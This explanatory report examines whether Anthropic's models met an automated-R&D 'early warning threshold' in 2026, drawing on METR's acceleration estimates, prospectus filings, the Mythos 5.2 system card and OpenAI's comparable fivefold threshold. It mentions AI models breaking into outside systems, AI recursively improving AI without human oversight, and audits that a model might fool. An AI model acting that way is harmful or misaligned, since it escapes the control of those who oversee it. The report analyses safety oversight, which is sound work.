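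METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". These conclusions are compatible because models are supposed to reach the threshold before they become dangerous.

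Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July 15. That doesn't contradict METR's finding, because someone who puts the chance of a crossing at 30% leans against it but can still call it plausible.

The policy sets no standard of proof for this question, so it doesn't settle what a 30% chance should lead to. To meet the pace condition, Anthropic has to "observe or expect" a doubling. If "expect" means a central estimate of at least two, then 1.97 falls just short. If a realistic possibility is enough, the company had met the condition in July. Under the default rule that Anthropic followed until February 2026, a 30% chance would have been more than enough to require a response.

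### METR's assessment inside the company

METR published a second, much broader report on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR produced it. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

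It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. This estimate rested mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| METR's analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
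|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

If 1.9 is the midpoint of the uncertainty, the interval leaves roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. This evidence is too weak for Anthropic to rule out having crossed the threshold, or for a critic to show that it probably has. The choice of method adds more doubt, since it can move the estimate anywhere from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold.

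METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. The policy requires only that automation *plausibly* explain a substantial part of the doubling, so the cause is much less in doubt than whether the pace has doubled.

Even a precise figure for the pace would not have settled the matter, because METR and the policy measure different things:

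- **The baseline.** METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy's baselines are the pace without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace before such help. If AI was already contributing by late 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and the true ratio is higher. If Anthropic once had an unusually fast stretch without AI, the ratio that counts is lower.
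- **Whose progress counts.** The 2025 policy referred to the world's most capable model. The July text refers only to "AI aggregate capabilities", which could mean Anthropic's models or everyone's. The pace is close to double on the first reading and well short of it on the second.
- **The kind of task.** METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. Models are worse at messy work that is hard to check, which "aggregate capabilities" presumably includes.

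METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone is probably the better guide.

Outsiders cannot do much to resolve these doubts. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is real, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research at one company would help its rivals do the same. But it means that companies will often be least willing to publish the best evidence about this trigger.

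Cotra thought that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold, but had no part in the project and saw only the public version. Cotra's judgement was about November, while the researchers who leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed were considering July, so they don't necessarily disagree. By one naive extrapolation in Cotra's essay, superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds.

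### The filings and the system card

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these months, and the law requires a company to warn investors about risks to its business. It filed its prospectus on October 26 and amended it twice. Zinner compared the versions:

| Date | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards |
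| November 2 | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 (system card) | Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold |

The company with the best access to the data admitted on November 2 that it had missed an acceleration as it happened. A trigger that depended only on observed progress could therefore be met for months before anyone knew.

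The last two statements can both be true, because a company can consistently think that its current model falls short and that the next few will arrive at double the old pace. The system card was about one model, whereas a rate of progress belongs to a series of models. The card also stated that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. In the filing, the company based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. The words "observe or expect" allow this.

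Counting expectations allows Anthropic to put safeguards in place before research accelerates. Benchmark scores reflect research that has already happened, so by the time they show an acceleration, faster research may have been under way for months without those safeguards.

The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check a forecast as they can check a result. METR could at least examine the acceleration already visible in Anthropic's data. The November 10 filing did not specify the future models, how much acceleration the company expected from them, or when. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A reader who followed only Anthropic's safety publications would have seen the system card but not the filing.

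### What meeting the threshold required

Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do at this threshold:

- **Security research.** It will fund and complete "moonshot" projects that look for unprecedented protection against the best-resourced attackers.
- **Records.** It will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems.
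- **Alignment assessments.** It will test Claude's behaviour systematically, including by studying the model's internal workings and by checking whether its own auditing methods can be fooled.
- **Jailbreak testing.** Its in-house testers should become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes together.
- **Reports.** It will publish its progress on all of these in Risk Reports, which at least one credible and disinterested outsider will review.

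These measures are useful, and the logs in particular address a danger Anthropic described to investors, that people could lose sight of processes that AI increasingly runs. But Anthropic had launched its moonshot projects by April, seven months before it declared the threshold met. None of the measures requires Anthropic to slow down, and the list sets no deadlines.

The 2025 policy set much stricter consequences. Its higher threshold required at least level 4 security and probably a written case about misaligned goals. If Anthropic fell short, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling. Security at roughly level 4 is now only an industry-wide recommendation.

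The current policy's two delay clauses, which depend on what rivals do, cover only models that cross this threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met without identifying a model that crosses it. It is unclear whether the clauses apply yet, because the threshold was defined for models and the condition Anthropic invoked concerns the pace of AI progress.

They would probably not require a delay even if they did. OpenAI's best model was close to Anthropic's in November, so Anthropic did not have a clear lead. Anthropic also says it will often lack the information to judge its rivals' precautions.

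On November 30, twenty days after the filing, Anthropic announced that it was delaying a training run and pausing a general release. Both measures go further than anything on the policy's list. The policy permits them, but meeting the threshold did not require them.

The policy, METR's two reports and the published accounts of the filing all predate the announcement, and none of them links the threshold to this delay or pause. The determination may have contributed, because Anthropic had told investors that it was "evaluating the implications". But the order of events is weak evidence for this, because AI models had broken into outside systems that year and companies had other reasons to be cautious. If the threshold did lead to the pause, Anthropic's executives chose that response and could have decided otherwise without breaking a promise.

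### How the company and its critics read it

Anthropic presents the acceleration as a serious risk that the industry must address together. Brinsa notes that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had named AI's growing role in building its successors as a leading concern and called on the industry to slow down. In the November 2 filing, as translated in IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the company said it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. It was considering another policy change to keep people in control of that work.

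Such a change would replace a question about pace with one about who makes the decisions, which is easier to check. It would also be the fourth time in a year that Anthropic has revised how it handles automated research.

Some critics think the company is playing down the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" of AI improving AI, by a company that expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. On this reading, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will not slow down unless others do. Crossing the threshold would then be a sign that the business plan is succeeding as much as a warning, and executives would have little reason to commit to an expensive response.

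*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the same critic, takes METR's findings as a sign that time is running out, because METR had found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear.

Other sceptics suspect the opposite. IT之家 points out that a prospectus is partly an advertisement, and that talk of models soon improving themselves could be a way to attract investors. But it also thinks Claude's progress in coding, mathematics and cybersecurity makes the warning worth taking seriously.

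Neither suspicion fits the whole record. Anthropic is unlikely to have been exaggerating when it told the public "less than a factor of 2" in August, since its private estimate was almost exactly two. If it had been determined to hide the acceleration, it would not have declared the threshold met in November, when its system card still left it room to deny this. The legal setting explains the filings more easily. Investors can sue a company for omitting a risk it knew about, so its lawyers have reason to disclose a threshold that it has probably met. No comparable penalty applies to a voluntary safety policy, which may be why the clearest statement about this trigger appeared in a financial document.

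### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI has a similar condition with a much higher bar. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress so that a generational improvement takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace is sustained for several months. The framework's example is going from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in about four weeks.

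In Anthropic's example, progress at twice the normal pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year, while five times the pace would mean about 59,000-fold growth. Even the top of METR's range for Anthropic, about three times the earlier pace, would be well below OpenAI's measure.

The fixed comparison with 2024 makes OpenAI's condition easier to apply in one respect, because nobody has to estimate how fast the company would be moving without AI. But people can disagree about what counts as a generation. The condition must also hold for several months, so OpenAI's response would come late by design unless it first recognised a superhuman researcher, whereas Anthropic can act on a forecast.

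OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a halt to development, while Anthropic's threshold leads to research, records and reports. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, High, for models whose effect is like giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. High requires stronger security but no halt.

If OpenAI doubled its 2024 pace, the step from o1 to o3 would take about ten weeks. That could be a dramatic acceleration by Anthropic's measure, but OpenAI would have to work at two and a half times that doubled pace before its speed alone required it to stop.
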